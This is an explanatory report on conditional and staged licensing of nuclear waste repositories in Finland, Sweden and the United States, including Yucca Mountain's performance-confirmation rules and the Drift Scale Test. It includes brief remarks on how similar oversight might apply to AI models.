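# Performance confirmation and conditional licensing: nuclear facilities, CO2 storage and AI systems

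## Approving a facility before its long-term safety can be tested

Conditional approval is permission to build or run something, subject to continued monitoring, later reviews or further licence stages, and the authority that gave it can withdraw it. Regulators use it when a facility could cause harm over a period far longer than anyone can test beforehand. It applies to nuclear reactors, radioactive waste repositories and, in the European Union, underground carbon dioxide storage. Legislators and researchers have also begun to consider it for AI systems, because a developer cannot fully establish before release how a model will behave once many people use it.

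Spent nuclear fuel is the clearest example of the difficulty. It stays hazardous for hundreds of thousands of years, but laboratory corrosion tests run for decades at most, so no one can test a repository for that long before approving it. Until a repository opens, the existing fuel has to be kept in interim stores, which stay safe only while people look after them. Finland keeps its fuel in such stores at its power plants, according to Xinhua's *Finnish regulator backs operating license for world's 1st spent nuclear fuel repository* (2026). In October 2026 the Finnish government granted the world's first operating licence for a spent-fuel repository, as World Nuclear News' *Posiva given go-ahead to operate Finnish used fuel repository* (2026) reports.

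### What a deep geological repository is

A deep geological repository is a set of tunnels and vaults, usually several hundred metres down, in which an operator places radioactive waste and intends to leave it there. Xinhua reports that Finland's tunnels are 400 to 450 metres deep in bedrock. The innermost barrier is the waste form, meaning the waste and the solid that holds it. Spent fuel is mostly a ceramic that dissolves very slowly in water, while the liquid left over from reprocessing is set in glass. A metal canister encloses the waste form. The Finnish canisters are made of iron, which bears the load, and copper, which resists corrosion. Clay fills the gap between the canister and the rock. It swells as it takes up water, which slows the flow past the canister and cushions the canister against small movements of the rock. The rock keeps the waste away from people and delays whatever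 escapes. When the last canister is in place, the operator fills the tunnels and seals the shafts and boreholes. After this step, called permanent closure, the repository has to rely on passive safety, meaning barriers and physical processes that need no human action.

Repository designs differ. The Waste Isolation Pilot Plant (WIPP) in New Mexico, which takes waste from the US nuclear weapons programme, lies in salt that slowly closes around the containers. The United States also designed a repository at Yucca Mountain in Nevada but never built it. That design would have used dry rock above the water table and metal drip shields over the waste, with no clay.

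The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian nuclear facilities in the United States, requires both natural and engineered barriers at Yucca Mountain, for reasons given in *Technical Criteria* in the Code of Federal Regulations. The geological record covers thousands to millions of years, but geologists can interpret it in more than one way. Engineers can specify a canister's properties much more precisely than a mountain's, but apart from a few archaeological and natural analogues, they have little experience of how complex structures perform beyond a few hundred years. With several barriers, a mistake about one need not make the whole repository fail. However, additional barriers help only to the extent that they fail for different reasons. If the same change in the groundwater corroded the canisters and degraded the clay, two barriers would be little better than one.

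### What the regulator approves

In Britain, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) grants a licence, a legal permission with conditions, to a named company for a named site once it is satisfied that the company can carry out the activities it plans there. ONR's *Regulatory Requirements for New Build* (2024) states that the licence does not cover the design. ONR must be confident that the design suits the site, but it need not have assessed the design before granting the licence. A licence can therefore come early and allow little. The Construction Index's *Sizewell C secures nuclear site licence* reports that the company behind Sizewell C, a power station project in Suffolk, still needed ONR's permission to begin nuclear construction after it obtained its site licence, and would need it again before later stages of construction and commissioning.

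Such a step is a hold point, meaning it may not begin until the regulator has checked stated conditions and agreed. ONR's *Nuclear Safety Permissioning* (2023) describes two kinds of hold point. Some rest on "primary powers" in the 36 standard licence conditions, and a company that breaches a condition commits an offence. Others rest on "derived powers", which the company gives the regulator through its own internal arrangements. These have no statutory basis, but ONR can fall back on the primary powers if the company disregards them. ONR may also place hold points on work that poses no immediate radiological hazard, such as construction, because early choices can rule out safer options. For example, changing a layout after the concrete has set would require demolition rather than a new drawing.

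The inspector assesses a document called the safety case, which sets out the argument and evidence that a facility is acceptably safe for a stated use. Bruno and Nys, in *The concept of Safety Case for Near Surface disposal*, quote a definition for repositories from the Nuclear Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body. Under that definition, the case must give grounds for believing that a closed repository will stay safe even "beyond the time when active control of the facility can be relied on". Unlike a reactor or a dam, a repository may eventually have no operator to watch and repair it.

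Much of the weight falls on one part of the safety case, the performance assessment, a probabilistic calculation of how the disposal system will behave and what doses or releases will follow. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Disposal of High-Level Radioactive Wastes in a Geologic Repository at Yucca Mountain* (2001) sets out the steps. Analysts list the features, events and processes that might affect the repository, from slow corrosion to earthquakes, with their probabilities. They examine what these would do to the barriers, singly and in sequence. Then they estimate the annual dose to a hypothetical person nearby, weighting each outcome by its probability. In simplified form, if scenario *i* has probability *pᵢ* and gives that person a dose *dᵢ(t)* in year *t*, the expected dose is

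*D(t) = Σ pᵢ · dᵢ(t)*

A scenario with a one in 100 chance of happening and a dose of 2 millisieverts (mSv, a unit of radiation dose) adds 0.02 mSv to the probability-weighted dose. Analysts may leave out events with less than one chance in 10,000 of happening over 10,000 years, or about one in 100 million per year.

The Code of Federal Regulations defines the hypothetical person who receives this dose. He or she lives above the most contaminated groundwater, has the same diet as the present residents of Amargosa Valley, Nevada, and drinks two litres of well water a day. The Department of Energy (DOE), which would build and run the repository, must assume that society, human biology and technology stay as they were when it applied for the licence, although nobody expects them to. This assumption settles questions that research could not answer, and so limits the dispute to how the rock, water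 and metal will behave. The NRC treats future drilling similarly. No historical or geological record could show how likely people are to drill into the site thousands of years from now, so DOE has to analyse one prescribed borehole through a waste package, separately from the main calculation.

### How long the periods are

Reactors come closest to ordinary engineering. The NRC licenses them for 40 years at first and can renew the licence 20 years at a time. The Department of Energy's *THE 80 CLUB* (2026) reports that 25 reactors at 13 plants had permission to run for 80 years by June 2026. For carbon dioxide storage, the European Union's *Directive 2009/31/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2009) requires at least 20 years between the closure of a store and the transfer of responsibility from its operator to the state, unless the authority is convinced sooner. Guidance from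 the European Commission (2016) says the authority must be convinced that all available evidence points to complete and permanent containment, so 20 years of monitoring is used to support a claim with no end date.

The repository periods are orders of magnitude longer. For WIPP, the Code of Federal Regulations sets a "regulatory time frame" of 10,000 years from disposal. For Yucca Mountain the period is a million years, with an annual dose limit of 0.15 mSv for the first 10,000 years and 1.0 mSv after that.

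| Facility | Period | What happens during it |
|---|---|---|
| US power reactor | 40 years, renewable to 80 | The operator runs the plant under inspection |
| CO2 store in the EU | 20 years by default, as a minimum | The closed store stays the operator's responsibility |
| WIPP | 10,000 years | Calculated releases must stay within limits |
| Yucca Mountain | 1 million years | Calculated doses must stay within limits |

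The rows measure different things. People can observe a reactor throughout its 80 years, but nearly all of a repository's regulated life falls after observation has ended. When the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2001) published the Yucca Mountain rule, it gave 50 years of operation and 50 of monitoring as an example of how long the licensing stages might take. Together, these are 1 per cent of 10,000 years and 0.01 per cent of a million. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets the radiation standards for both US sites. Its rules for WIPP allow analysts to take credit for active control of the site for no more than 100 years after disposal (Code of Federal Regulations, 2013).

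### Reasonable expectation and reasonable assurance

How sure must a regulator be about the next million years? Proof, in the words of the Code of Federal Regulations, is "not to be had in the ordinary sense of the word", a phrase that also stands in the EPA's standard for WIPP. For the time after closure the NRC asks instead for a "reasonable expectation" that the repository will comply. Section 63.304 of the Code of Federal Regulations gives this standard four features:

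1. It requires less than absolute proof, because the uncertainty of long-term projection puts absolute proof out of reach.
2. It takes account of the inherently greater uncertainty in long-term projections of the repository's performance.
3. It does not allow analysts to leave out an important parameter simply because they cannot quantify it with high confidence.
4. It directs the analysis to the full range of defensible and reasonable parameter values, and not only to the extremes.

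The allowance for uncertainty makes the test easier to meet, but the ban on dropping awkward parameters makes it harder, because applicants cannot make a calculation look cleaner by leaving out what they understand least.

For the operating period, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires "reasonable assurance", its usual standard for plants under a licensee's active control. It first proposed the same standard for the period after closure, but the EPA objected. According to the NRC, the EPA thought the phrase had acquired a connotation that could lead analysts to use worst-case values for every important parameter. A licensing decision based on such values would assess a repository that almost certainly will not exist. If each of five independent parameters has a 5 per cent chance of being worse than the analyst assumes, the chance that all five are worse at once is 0.05⁵, or about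 three in ten million.

The NRC replied that it had never meant to require extreme values or to compare the 95th percentile of the dose estimates with the limit. It adopted the EPA's phrase anyway, to avoid misunderstanding. By the NRC's account, the new wording did not make the standard less strict, although one commenter on the draft rule believed that most people in the field read "reasonable assurance" as the stricter phrase. A clearer difference between the two periods is that inspectors can discover an error and the operator can correct it while the repository operates, but after closure there may be nobody to do either.

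Avoiding worst cases also has a drawback. Compliance at Yucca Mountain depends on the arithmetic mean of the projected doses, and that mean can be lower when analysts know less about when a failure will happen, an effect specialists call risk dilution. Suppose that some failure is certain to give a person 5 mSv a year for 1,000 years, but analysts know only that it will begin at some point in the next 100,000 years. In a typical year, the chance that the failure is under way is about one in a hundred, so the expected dose is 0.05 mSv, well below either limit. Yet whenever the failure begins, the actual dose will be far above both for 1,000 years. If the analysts learned the date, the calculated dose for those years would rise to 5 mSv and the repository would fail to comply.

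The EPA's containment standard for WIPP, in the Code of Federal Regulations, is less affected by uncertainty about when a release will occur, because it limits the total release over 10,000 years. The chance of exceeding a set quantity must be below one in 10, and the chance of exceeding ten times that quantity must be below one in 1,000. However, the total release alone is not enough to work out what dose a person would receive, which is why the EPA has a separate dose limit for individuals.

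### The four parts of conditional approval

A reasonable expectation of safety can be wrong, so regulators set up ways to check it and act on the results. Conditional approval has four parts: an initial finding, a comparison of measurements with predictions, scheduled re-review, and the power to reverse the decision.

The regulator's first finding allows construction or use to begin. In its 2001 rule the Nuclear Regulatory Commission accepted that it would know less when it authorised construction than at any later stage. A regulator at this stage has to decide how much evidence is enough before the decisive evidence can exist. For an AI model, most of what a regulator could examine at that point would be the developer's own tests, and it would have to judge what those tests can establish about the model's behaviour in use.

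Once work is under way, someone has to compare measurements with the predictions on which the approval was based. At Yucca Mountain, the NRC calls this performance confirmation. The main questions are which quantities are worth measuring, how far a reading may depart from the model before anyone must act, and whether good readings over a few decades are evidence about what happens over millennia. For AI, the first question is whether developers make predictions about their models that are specific enough for a measurement to contradict.

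In a scheduled re-review, the regulator reopens the case at a fixed interval even if nothing has gone wrong. Reactors outside the United States commonly go through a periodic safety review every ten years, and the EPA must periodically recertify that WIPP still complies with the standard under which it was first certified. Do such reviews change what operators do, or do they mostly confirm the regulator's earlier decisions? What interval would suit AI models, which developers revise or replace within months?

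An authority also has powers to stop or reverse a project, from halting work to having buried waste removed and revoking the licence. What can it still undo at each stage, how much would that cost, and how often has any regulator used these powers? A provider can alter or switch off a hosted AI model because it runs on the provider's own computers. Anyone can download, copy and run the trained parameters of an open-weight model, so it is unclear what revoking permission for one would accomplish.

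## Licensing in stages: the spent-fuel repositories of Finland and Sweden

Finland and Sweden intend to bury their spent fuel by the same method, KBS-3. The Finnish company Posiva and the Swedish company SKB, both owned by nuclear utilities, developed it together over several decades. Each canister of fuel goes into its own hole in a bedrock tunnel, and the company backfills the tunnel once its holes are full. The two countries license the method differently. The Finnish government decides on the project in principle, then on construction, and then on operation. The Swedish government decided once, in 2022, and left the later steps to a court and a regulator.

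### Finland: the decision in principle and the investigation underground

Under Finnish law, the government cannot license a nuclear facility of this importance without first making a decision in principle that the project serves the overall good of society. It may not decide in favour without the consent of the host municipality's council, and parliament then confirms or rejects the decision. Posiva's site is the island of Olkiluoto, in the municipality of Eurajoki. The government approved it in December 2000 and parliament ratified the decision in May 2001, according to the assessment of the construction plans by Finland's Radiation and Nuclear Safety Authority (STUK, 2015).

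The evidence at this stage came from surface surveys and boreholes, since nobody had dug to the disposal depth. The decision committed little money, but it narrowed the search to one place and allowed Posiva to excavate an underground research facility, Onkalo, there. It was also the only stage with a municipal veto, so Eurajoki had to decide whether to use it before most of the evidence about its bedrock existed. Formally, the choice stayed open. According to a later decision-in-principle document from the Eduskunta, the Finnish parliament, disposal would not finally rule out a different solution if a good reason for one appeared.

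Posiva used Onkalo to study the rock at depth and to show that it could build the tunnels, but it also planned from the start to make Onkalo part of the repository. STUK therefore supervised Onkalo's excavation as if Onkalo were already a nuclear facility. Accounts of the project's age differ because of this double purpose. eNCA's *Finland grants licence for world's first nuclear waste repository* (2026) gives 22 years from the start of construction to the operating licence, counting from the first digging at Onkalo in 2004, while World Nuclear News dates construction of the repository itself to December 2016. Using the research facility for the repository saved a second excavation, and it meant that Posiva had excavated part of the repository before it knew whether the rock was suitable.

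### The construction licence and what STUK left for later

Posiva applied for a construction licence in December 2012. STUK gave its opinion in February 2015, and the government granted the licence that November. STUK had reviewed a preliminary safety analysis, a safety case for the period after closure and a probabilistic risk assessment, and had inspected Posiva and its suppliers. It also had results from trials at the Äspö laboratory in Sweden, where Posiva and SKB had practised placing the canister, the clay around it and the tunnel backfill.

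STUK concluded that the facility "can be constructed to be safe". This is a weaker finding than that the facility will be safe, and STUK attached a list of matters that Posiva still had to settle:

| Matter left open in 2015 | What STUK still wanted | When |
|---|---|---|
| Design of the plant's systems | Enough detail for STUK to verify | Before Posiva built the structures or made the components |
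| Installing the canister, clay and backfill | Tests showing that Posiva could install them accurately | Before it excavated the deposition tunnels |
| Choosing suitable rock for each canister | Proof that the classification method was reliable | While it built the first deposition tunnels |
| Performance of the barriers | Further development work | Between the construction and operating licences |
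| Long-term safety case | A clearer, more traceable and more reliable argument | In the operating licence application |
| Vault for low- and intermediate-level waste | More detailed plans, and an estimate of how the different wastes would affect each other | Before construction of the disposal facility |

Some security arrangements were also unfinished, and the International Atomic Energy Agency and the European Commission had not fully worked out how to keep track of nuclear material that inspectors could no longer reach.

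The list shows how a staged licence sorts uncertainties by when they must be resolved. STUK put the installation tests before the tunnels because if Posiva found out afterwards that it could not place the clay accurately, it would have cut into the host rock for nothing. STUK let the rock classification wait because Posiva could test that method only by digging. The safety case is harder to postpone. STUK accepted it as good enough for construction but asked for a more reliable version later, by which time Posiva would have built most of the plant.

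Posiva built the encapsulation plant, where machines will seal the fuel into canisters. Work began in the summer of 2019, more than two years before Posiva applied to operate the plant, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Posiva repository clears safety review*.

### Why the operating review took until 2026

Posiva applied for the operating licence on 30 December 2021 and asked for it to start in March 2024. The government could not grant it without a favourable opinion from STUK, which began its review in May 2022 once it had enough material. The Ministry of Economic Affairs and Employment wanted the opinion by the end of 2023, but later extended the deadline to the end of 2024, then the end of 2025, then the end of June 2026. STUK missed the last deadline and published its opinion on 4 August 2026, 31 months after the first.

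STUK reported several causes of the delay. Its January 2025 press release, *Statement on the operating licence for a nuclear waste final disposal facility*, described deficiencies and inconsistencies in Posiva's documents. Posiva was also still making technical changes to the disposal system, and even the smallest change needed a detailed description and a check against the long-term safety case. Later in 2025, STUK still lacked most of the test-run reports for systems important to safety, according to World Nuclear News' *Finnish regulator on track for repository decision by year-end*.

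One of the changes affected a main barrier. Posiva had replaced the clay in its original plans with a different one, as World Nuclear News' *Further delay in Finnish repository licence review* reports, and at the third extension STUK was still waiting for a demonstration of how the new clay would perform. STUK had also found uncertainties in the safety case whose effect on long-term safety nobody had yet analysed. The barriers and the safety case were both on the 2015 list of postponed questions.

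STUK also had doubts about the company. In the January release, it reported schedule pressure at Posiva that might lead the company to proceed before fully taking account of its plans or the nuclear requirements. STUK had tightened its supervision of Posiva's organisation in the autumn of 2024, and in 2025 it began using incident-investigation methods to find the causes of what it had observed.

In one respect, the delay shows a hold point working. If STUK had answered by the end of 2023, it would have approved a system that Posiva was still altering, based on documents that contradicted one another. Although Posiva was in a hurry, STUK was not, and the ministry extended the deadline each time instead of pressing for an answer.

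However, the delay is weaker evidence than its length suggests. Much of it came from incomplete paperwork, and STUK has not attributed any of it to a fault that would have made the repository unsafe. In its annual report for 2025, Posiva described "small delays" in a process that had otherwise gone fairly well. Waiting was also unusually easy, because spent fuel is stored in pools for 20 to 50 years before encapsulation. The delay of two and a half years cost Posiva money but created no urgent safety problem elsewhere. A regulator would find it harder to hold back a power station during an electricity shortage.

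### The 2026 opinion and the licence

In August 2026 STUK found that the facility met the legal safety requirements, but again left some matters for later. It proposed an earlier first periodic safety assessment, an update of the long-term safety case and additions to certain plans (World Nuclear News, *Finnish regulator gives positive decision on used fuel repository*, 2026). Posiva must also submit detailed plans and a safety justification for a waste disposal space before it starts building that space (Lohi, *STUK puoltaa käyttölupaa ydinjätteen loppusijoitukselle Olkiluotoon*, 2026). That space is probably the vault for low- and intermediate-level waste. If so, STUK has now postponed the same question at two successive licences, which is reasonable because excavation of the vault has not begun.

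The government granted the licence on 22 October 2026. Its main terms, according to World Nuclear News, allow Posiva to dispose of up to 6,500 tonnes of uranium in spent fuel, or about 3,300 canisters, and require it to give STUK a periodic safety assessment and an updated long-term safety justification within ten years. They also require Posiva to preserve essential repository data for the state, which becomes responsible for the fuel after closure. The licence runs to the end of 2070, according to Demokraatti's *Posivalle vihreää valoa* (2026).

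Posiva cannot finish the work in that time. It plans to place at most 60 canisters a year and expects disposal to continue into the 2120s. Even at that rate from the start of 2027, it would have placed 2,640 by the end of 2070. At the average pace of a hundred-year operation, it would have placed about 1,450. A future government will therefore have to decide whether disposal continues. Different rules may govern that decision, because parliament passed a new Nuclear Energy Act in 2026 (Eduskunta, *Eduskunnan vastaus EV 110/2026 vp*, 2026). Under the reform, as the economic affairs committee described it, the authorities can extend an operating licence if it meets conditions set in the law, and STUK and the ministry handle the technical detail separately from the licence (Eduskunta, *Valiokunnan mietintö TaVM 21/2026 vp*, 2026).

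The ten-year assessment comes early enough that Posiva can still change its practice for most of the fuel if the assessment reveals a problem with the clay or the way the company selects rock. By October 2036 Posiva could have placed at most about 600 canisters, less than a fifth of the total, and probably fewer because operations start slowly. Much of the repository will not have been excavated by then either. Nuclear News' *Posiva begins drilling disposal holes at Finland's Onkalo repository* (2026) describes a first disposal tunnel 330 metres long with room for about 30 canisters, one of roughly 100 tunnels that Posiva will excavate over the century. Correcting a problem with canisters already in backfilled tunnels would be much harder, although STUK judged in 2015 that retrieving them was technically feasible.

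Even with the government's licence, Posiva is still not allowed to put any fuel underground. STUK first has to inspect the facility and confirm that it meets all the conditions for safe operation, which includes verifying the remaining tests and inspections in the plant and the tunnels. In August Posiva hoped to be ready by the end of 2026, but it gave no starting date when the licence came.

### Sweden's two tracks

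SKB applied in 2011 to build its repository at Forsmark, in the municipality of Östhammar. The Land and Environment Court in Nacka examined the application under the Environmental Code, and in parallel the Swedish Radiation Safety Authority (SSM) examined it under the Nuclear Activities Act. Both advised the government, which would decide whether to approve the repository.

In January 2018 SSM recommended approval, but the court advised against it unless SKB produced better evidence that the copper canisters would resist corrosion. SKB submitted more material in 2019, and SSM stood by its recommendation. Östhammar's council, which also had a veto, voted in favour in October 2020. The council could read the court's and SSM's opinions before it voted, whereas Eurajoki had to decide before Onkalo existed. The Swedish government approved the repository in January 2022.

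SKB could not start work on that approval alone. The case returned to the court, which set environmental conditions and granted a permit in October 2024. SSM also has to approve a preliminary safety report before SKB excavates the repository, an updated one before trial operation and a further one before routine operation. Trial operation gives the regulator a check that a single operating licence would not, because SKB will have to report on its experience with real canisters before it can move to full-scale disposal.

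SKB began preparing the site at Forsmark in January 2025, but it still needed SSM's approval of the preliminary report before it could excavate. It expects construction to take about ten years, so the reports on trial and routine operation would come in the 2030s. As of late 2026, the Swedish project is therefore about a decade behind the Finnish one.

Elected politicians have a smaller role in the later stages of licensing in Sweden than in Finland. In Finland, the government had to approve operation 11 years after it approved construction. In Sweden, the 2022 licence covers both construction and operation, and SSM decides whether SKB may proceed to each next step. This keeps later safety decisions away from ministers who may want the project finished. It also means that no minister has to take responsibility for the decision to start burying fuel.

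### Does money already spent make refusal less likely?

The main objection to licensing in stages is that each stage makes it more expensive to refuse the next licence. The sunk-cost fallacy is part of the problem, but the problem would remain even if everyone ignored money already spent. Suppose a repository costs €5 billion and an alternative costs €4 billion. The alternative is cheaper at the outset, but once the company has spent €3 billion on the repository, finishing it costs only €2 billion, half as much as the alternative. The case for finishing the repository is then much stronger, even though nothing about the rock or the canisters has improved.

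The final political decision in Finland fits the objection. On the day STUK gave its opinion, the environment minister, Sari Multala, expected the government to grant the licence unanimously and foresaw no problems, according to Demokraatti's *Ympäristöministeri* (2026). Posiva drilled its first hole for a real canister later that month, two months before the government decided. Multala's explanation, though, was that all the governing parties strongly supported nuclear energy, so they might have been just as willing to grant the licence if Posiva had spent nothing.

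Past spending does not appear to have softened the demands of the regulator, STUK, which seem to have grown as the project advanced. STUK took about 26 months to give an opinion on the construction application and 55 months on the operating application, and by the second review it was investigating the company's organisation as well as its documents. The law helps keep cost out of its judgment, because STUK has to decide whether the facility meets the safety requirements without considering the cost of the alternatives. The government weighs the wider interests of society, but it cannot license a facility that STUK has found unsafe. The state's money is not at risk either, since the two utilities that own Posiva have to pay for disposal.

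A regulator can also become attached to a project it hasn't funded. STUK and its outside experts have spent more than 250 person-years overseeing this one since 2000, according to Xinhua, and Petteri Tiippana, the director general who signed the 2015 opinion, also led STUK when it gave the 2026 one. To refuse the operating licence, STUK would have had to say that a site and a method it had supervised for a quarter of a century were not good enough. Nothing in the public record shows that this influenced its judgement. But long supervision gives a regulator both expertise and an attachment to the project, so a second opinion from people with no history in it would be a sensible check, and Sweden's court provided something close to one.

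That court's advice in 2018 is also the closest either country has come to a refusal. It came before SKB had built anything at Forsmark, and the government approved the project four years later. No authority in either country has turned down a repository after construction began. Sunk costs may have discouraged refusal, or the repositories may have been sound, and two projects are too few to distinguish these explanations. The Finnish record shows that a regulator can make a company wait, correct its documents and justify a change of clay after most of the money has been spent. Whether the regulator could also refuse the project at that point is untested.

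STUK's inspection is the last decision before the first canister goes underground. A refusal at that stage would mainly cost money. The fuel would stay in its pools, and the tunnels would stay empty. After the first canister is buried, a refusal would also mean deciding whether to leave the buried canisters in place or retrieve them, which would put workers at some risk.

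## Checking predictions during construction and operation: the Yucca Mountain rule

STUK gave each of its postponed questions a deadline, usually the next licence. For Yucca Mountain, the NRC required continuous checking from the first site investigations until the repository is sealed. This duty, called performance confirmation, is in Subpart F of the Yucca Mountain rule (Part 63 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations). DOE never received permission to build the repository, so it carried out only the tests it had begun while investigating the site. The construction and operating phases of the programme exist only as detailed rules and plans.

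### The procedure in Subpart F

The programme is meant to test the information the NRC relied on when it allowed DOE to build the repository and then to bury waste in it. DOE first records a baseline, the state of the rock and water before its own work disturbs them. It then measures the parameters named in its plan and compares the readings with the original design assumptions. If they differ significantly, DOE has to decide whether to change the design or the construction method. It then reports to the NRC the difference, its effect on the repository's performance and the changes DOE recommends.

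Section 63.131, which sets out the general duties, requires DOE to collect data that indicate, "where practicable", whether conditions underground are within the limits assumed in the licensing review and whether the barriers are working as intended. The monitoring must not harm the barriers. For example, a borehole drilled for an instrument can become a path for water.

Section 63.132 requires DOE to map and measure the rock during construction and operation, and to monitor how the underground openings respond to heat until permanent closure. Section 63.133 requires DOE to begin testing engineered parts such as seals, backfill and drip shields early in construction. If the design includes backfill, DOE must show that it can place and compact the material properly before permanent placement begins. Similarly, before Posiva cut the deposition tunnels, STUK wanted proof that the company could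 install the clay.

Under section 63.134, DOE must monitor waste packages representative of those it buries, in representative surroundings, and run laboratory experiments on their internal condition. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission explained in 2001 that it wanted this because the long-term performance assumed for the package materials was based on short-term experiments.

The draft rule had included a minimum list of geotechnical parameters to measure. DOE objected to the list, and the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, wanted all three of the detailed sections deleted. The NRC kept the sections but dropped the list. The design was still changing, so the NRC could not tell whether the list would later prove too short or include items with no technical justification. Instead, DOE would propose the parameters, and the NRC would review them with the licence application.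 DOE also asked to limit the programme to data that bear on the long-term performance assessment. The NRC refused because it also wanted evidence about the operating period, especially about whether DOE could still take the waste out.

Other commenters thought the NRC was relying too heavily on a single calculation of the whole system. The NRC's older, general rules had set separate numerical limits for individual parts of a repository, but the Yucca Mountain rule does not. The NRC replied that performance confirmation partly addressed this concern. The programme therefore partly replaced those limits, which makes it more important how strictly anyone must act on its results.

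### What the results could change

Several other sections of the rule specify what DOE must do with the measurements. Before the NRC can license DOE to receive waste, DOE must update its application with the data it gathered during construction and the results of research into its designs and models (63.24). The construction authorisation must also require DOE to report any site data outside the predicted limits (63.32).

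The same authorisation restricts later changes to the repository's features, which fall into three classes by importance to health and safety. For the most important features, DOE must give 60 days' notice, the public must have 30 days' notice of a chance to request a hearing, and the NRC must approve the change. Changes in the middle class need notice and approval but no opportunity for a hearing. Changes in the least important class need only 60 days' notice from DOE, unless the NRC orders it to wait for approval.

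DOE may make other changes without an amendment if they pass the tests in section 63.44. It needs an amendment if a change would cause more than a minimal increase in the likelihood or consequences of an accident or malfunction, create the possibility of a new kind of accident, or depart from the approved method of analysis. It must keep a written evaluation of each change it makes without an amendment and send the NRC a summary at least every 24 months.

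The NRC's strongest power is in section 63.42, which makes every licence subject to revocation, suspension or modification "for cause". The NRC can also demand written statements from DOE at any time to help it decide whether to act. DOE must report an unexpected reading, but any further action is a matter of judgement.

DOE needs a separate licence amendment to close the repository permanently, and to get it DOE must update the performance assessment with the confirmation data. The NRC added this explicit link after the EPA asked for it in comments on the draft. The design must keep retrieval possible until the programme is complete and the NRC has reviewed the results (63.111(e)). DOE must be able to start removing any or all of the waste at any time up to 50 years after the first emplacement, unless the NRC sets a different period. In 1981 the NRC proposed 110 years for repositories in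 general, but after public comment it decided that this was excessive. It called the 50 years provisional and left DOE free to design for longer.

Retrieval would be slow. A schedule counts as reasonable if removing the waste takes about as long as building the repository and emplacing the waste did. If construction and emplacement took 50 years and DOE discovered a serious fault in year 50, the last package might not come out until year 100.

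### How DOE chose what to measure

DOE's contractor described the selection in Bechtel SAIC's *Performance Confirmation Plan* (2004). Specialists first listed more than 300 candidate activities, each a combination of something to measure and a way of measuring it. They then scored each candidate on three questions:

1. How sensitive is the performance of the repository, or of one of its barriers, to this parameter?
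2. How confident are we in what we already know about it?
3. How accurately would this test measure it?

A parameter scored well if it mattered a great deal, was poorly understood and could be measured accurately. The solubility of very short-lived radionuclides, for example, would score badly because they decay too quickly to add to anyone's dose. Managers weighted each question, and the analysts combined the scores into a single value for each activity. Cost had only a minor influence. The managers then compared whole sets of activities and chose one. In later reviews, they merged or removed some of the activities in that set and added a few others.

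Twenty activities remained. Eleven continued work from the site investigation and nine would begin during construction or operation. Bechtel SAIC reported that 17 of them bore on the performance assessment and three on whether the waste could still be retrieved. DOE's *Yucca Mountain Repository License Application* (2008) groups the same 20 by the section of the rule they were meant to satisfy:

| Part of the rule | Activities | Examples |
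|---|---|---|
| General duties (63.131) | 11 | Rainfall, seepage into tunnels, groundwater levels and chemistry, dust on the packages |
| Rock and design parameters (63.132) | 4 | Mapping of faults and fractures, earthquakes, deformation of tunnels |
| Design testing (63.133) | 1 | Seals and backfill |
| Waste packages (63.134) | 4 | Condition of the packages, corrosion of metal samples, dissolution of the waste form |

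Several activities depended on a "thermally accelerated drift", a tunnel that DOE would leave unventilated. Ventilation would keep the ordinary emplacement tunnels cooler and drier than they would be after closure. DOE hoped the unventilated tunnel would approximate post-closure conditions while it could still monitor them, using metal samples exposed in the tunnel and instruments in the surrounding rock.

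This was a sensible way to spend a limited monitoring budget, and it left a traceable reason for each choice. Its weakness is that the first question relies largely on the same models that the programme is supposed to check. If the models leave out a process, they cannot show that performance is sensitive to it, so the parameter that would reveal the omission gets a low score. The specialists' own knowledge offered some protection, since they drew up the candidates and judged how well each was understood. But when DOE re-examined the list in 2005 and again in 2007 and 2008, it compared the 20 activities with newer versions of the performance assessment. Both times it concluded that it needed no new activities, although after the first review it changed the waste-form tests to cover magma intrusion.

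### The Drift Scale Test

By then, DOE had finished a large experiment of the kind the programme would have needed. In the Drift Scale Test, researchers heated a tunnel 47.5 metres long and 5 metres in diameter inside the mountain, in one of the rock layers intended for the repository. Nine electric heaters the size of waste packages lay on the floor. Another 50, in boreholes in the side walls, supplied the heat that neighbouring tunnels would have given off. The heaters ran from December 1997 to January 2002 and brought the tunnel wall to about 200°C. The researchers then monitored the cooling for about four more years.

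According to the models, water in the pores of the nearby rock would boil, and the vapour would move outwards through fractures and condense where the rock was cooler. Much of the condensate would then drain down past the heated zone. The drainage mattered because water that collected above the tunnels could later drip onto the packages.

The measured temperatures agreed closely with the models. Mukhopadhyay and Tsang, of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, reported in 2003 that the simulated mean temperature was within 1°C of the measured mean through the first two years of heating. An average over many sensors can hide larger errors at particular places, but the comparison is still a demanding test of the predicted heat flow through the rock. For moisture, the agreement was only qualitative. The instruments showed drying near the heaters and wetter rock further out, as the models predicted.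 Moisture is harder to predict than temperature and matters more for corrosion.

The main surprise was that vapour escaped through the bulkhead sealing the heated tunnel, and nobody was measuring how much. NRC staff raised the loss with DOE because it could have distorted the results. Modellers therefore revised their simulations to let vapour out at the bulkhead. Mukhopadhyay and Tsang calculated that the escaping vapour carried away at most 13 per cent of the energy put in. They also simulated a perfectly sealed bulkhead and found that the moisture in the fractures would have differed too little for the instruments to detect.

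The researchers took this as a sign that the leak had not spoiled the test, which is reasonable. But it also means the moisture measurements could not distinguish between two quite different accounts of where the water went. The test was good evidence for the heat model but only moderate evidence for the water model. The researchers mainly revised their description of the experiment and changed their understanding of the mountain much less.

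### Who decides that a difference is significant?

Nobody could have said whether the leak mattered without the modelling. The same would be true of most discrepancies under Subpart F, where DOE's duty to act depends on a difference being "significant". The rule gives no numerical threshold for significance and no method for finding one. Section 63.10 also uses the word, requiring DOE to tell the NRC within two working days about information with a significant implication for public health and safety. DOE breaches that particular requirement only if it fails to report information that it has itself identified as significant.

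Commenters on the 1999 draft of the rule had raised a similar question when they asked the NRC to state how much uncertainty in the performance assessment would be acceptable. The NRC answered in 2001 that such a limit was "neither practical nor appropriate" because knowledge of the site was still developing, the design was unsettled, and a single figure could not cover measurement scatter, modelling assumptions and expert judgement. These are also good reasons for leaving a numerical trigger out of the rule. They are less persuasive once an applicant has a design and a model, because it can then say what it expects to observe for each parameter.

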